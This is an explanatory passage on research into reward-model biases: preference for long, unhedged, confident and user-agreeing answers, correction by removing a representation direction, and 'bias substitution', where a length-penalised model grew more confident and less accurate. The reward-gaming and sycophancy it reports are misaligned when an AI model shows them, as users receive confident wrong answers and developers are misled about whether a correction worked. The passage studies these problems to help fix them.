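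All five evaluators also preferred wrong answers without a hedge to the same answers with one. When only the right answer had a hedge, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

To reduce these biases, the researchers edited the reward model's internal representation of an answer, a list of numbers h. For length, they averaged h over long right answers and over short ones, and used the difference to find a direction p that represents length. They then removed that direction:

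h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here p has length 1, p · h measures how far the answer lies in that direction, and α sets how much of it to remove. Setting α = 1 greatly reduced the length bias without making the models less accurate on short answers. A similar correction for hedges made them more accurate when the right answer was hedged. After this correction, the models still preferred direct answers when they had identified the right answer, but preferred hedged answers when they had not.

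But a cue can also carry real information inside the judge, so the right amount to remove depends on the model. In another test, Fein and colleagues labelled right answers with low, medium or high confidence and checked whether reward models' preference for high confidence correlated with judging the question correctly. For one model, removing half of the confidence signal barely changed the correlation (from 0.350 to 0.353), but removing all of it lowered the correlation to 0.129. For another, removing all of it raised the correlation from 0.182 to 0.386.

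The correction failed the test for agreement with users. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models preferred it on 24% to 63% of questions they could otherwise answer. The researchers couldn't reduce this without causing other problems, such as making the models less willing to agree with users who were right.

### How one bias can replace another

When a judge stops rewarding one surface cue, training can still raise a model's score through another. For example, a reward model might give 3 points for extra length, 2 for sounding more confident and 1 for correcting an error. If training can make only one change, it will lengthen the answer. Without the points for length, it will make the answer sound more confident and leave the error in place.

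In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small language model with a reward that subtracted points for every token in an answer. Its answers became shorter, but it expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at about their original levels, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy on open-ended questions.

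The researchers interpret this as pressure shifting from length to confidence. But hedges and reasoning also take up words, so a model under pressure to be brief may drop both even if the reward model doesn't favour confidence. Either way, a developer who measured only length would think the correction had worked.

Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers may not reveal the problem either, because a language model trained with it will write answers unlike those in the set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and a harmful overcorrection can all produce the same scores on such a set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting these biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the correction had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another.

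One recommended test is to use the corrected reward model to train a language model or select its answers, and then measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy together. Fein and colleagues did part of this for their length correction by having reward models choose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem. The correction raised the average accuracy of the chosen answers only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.
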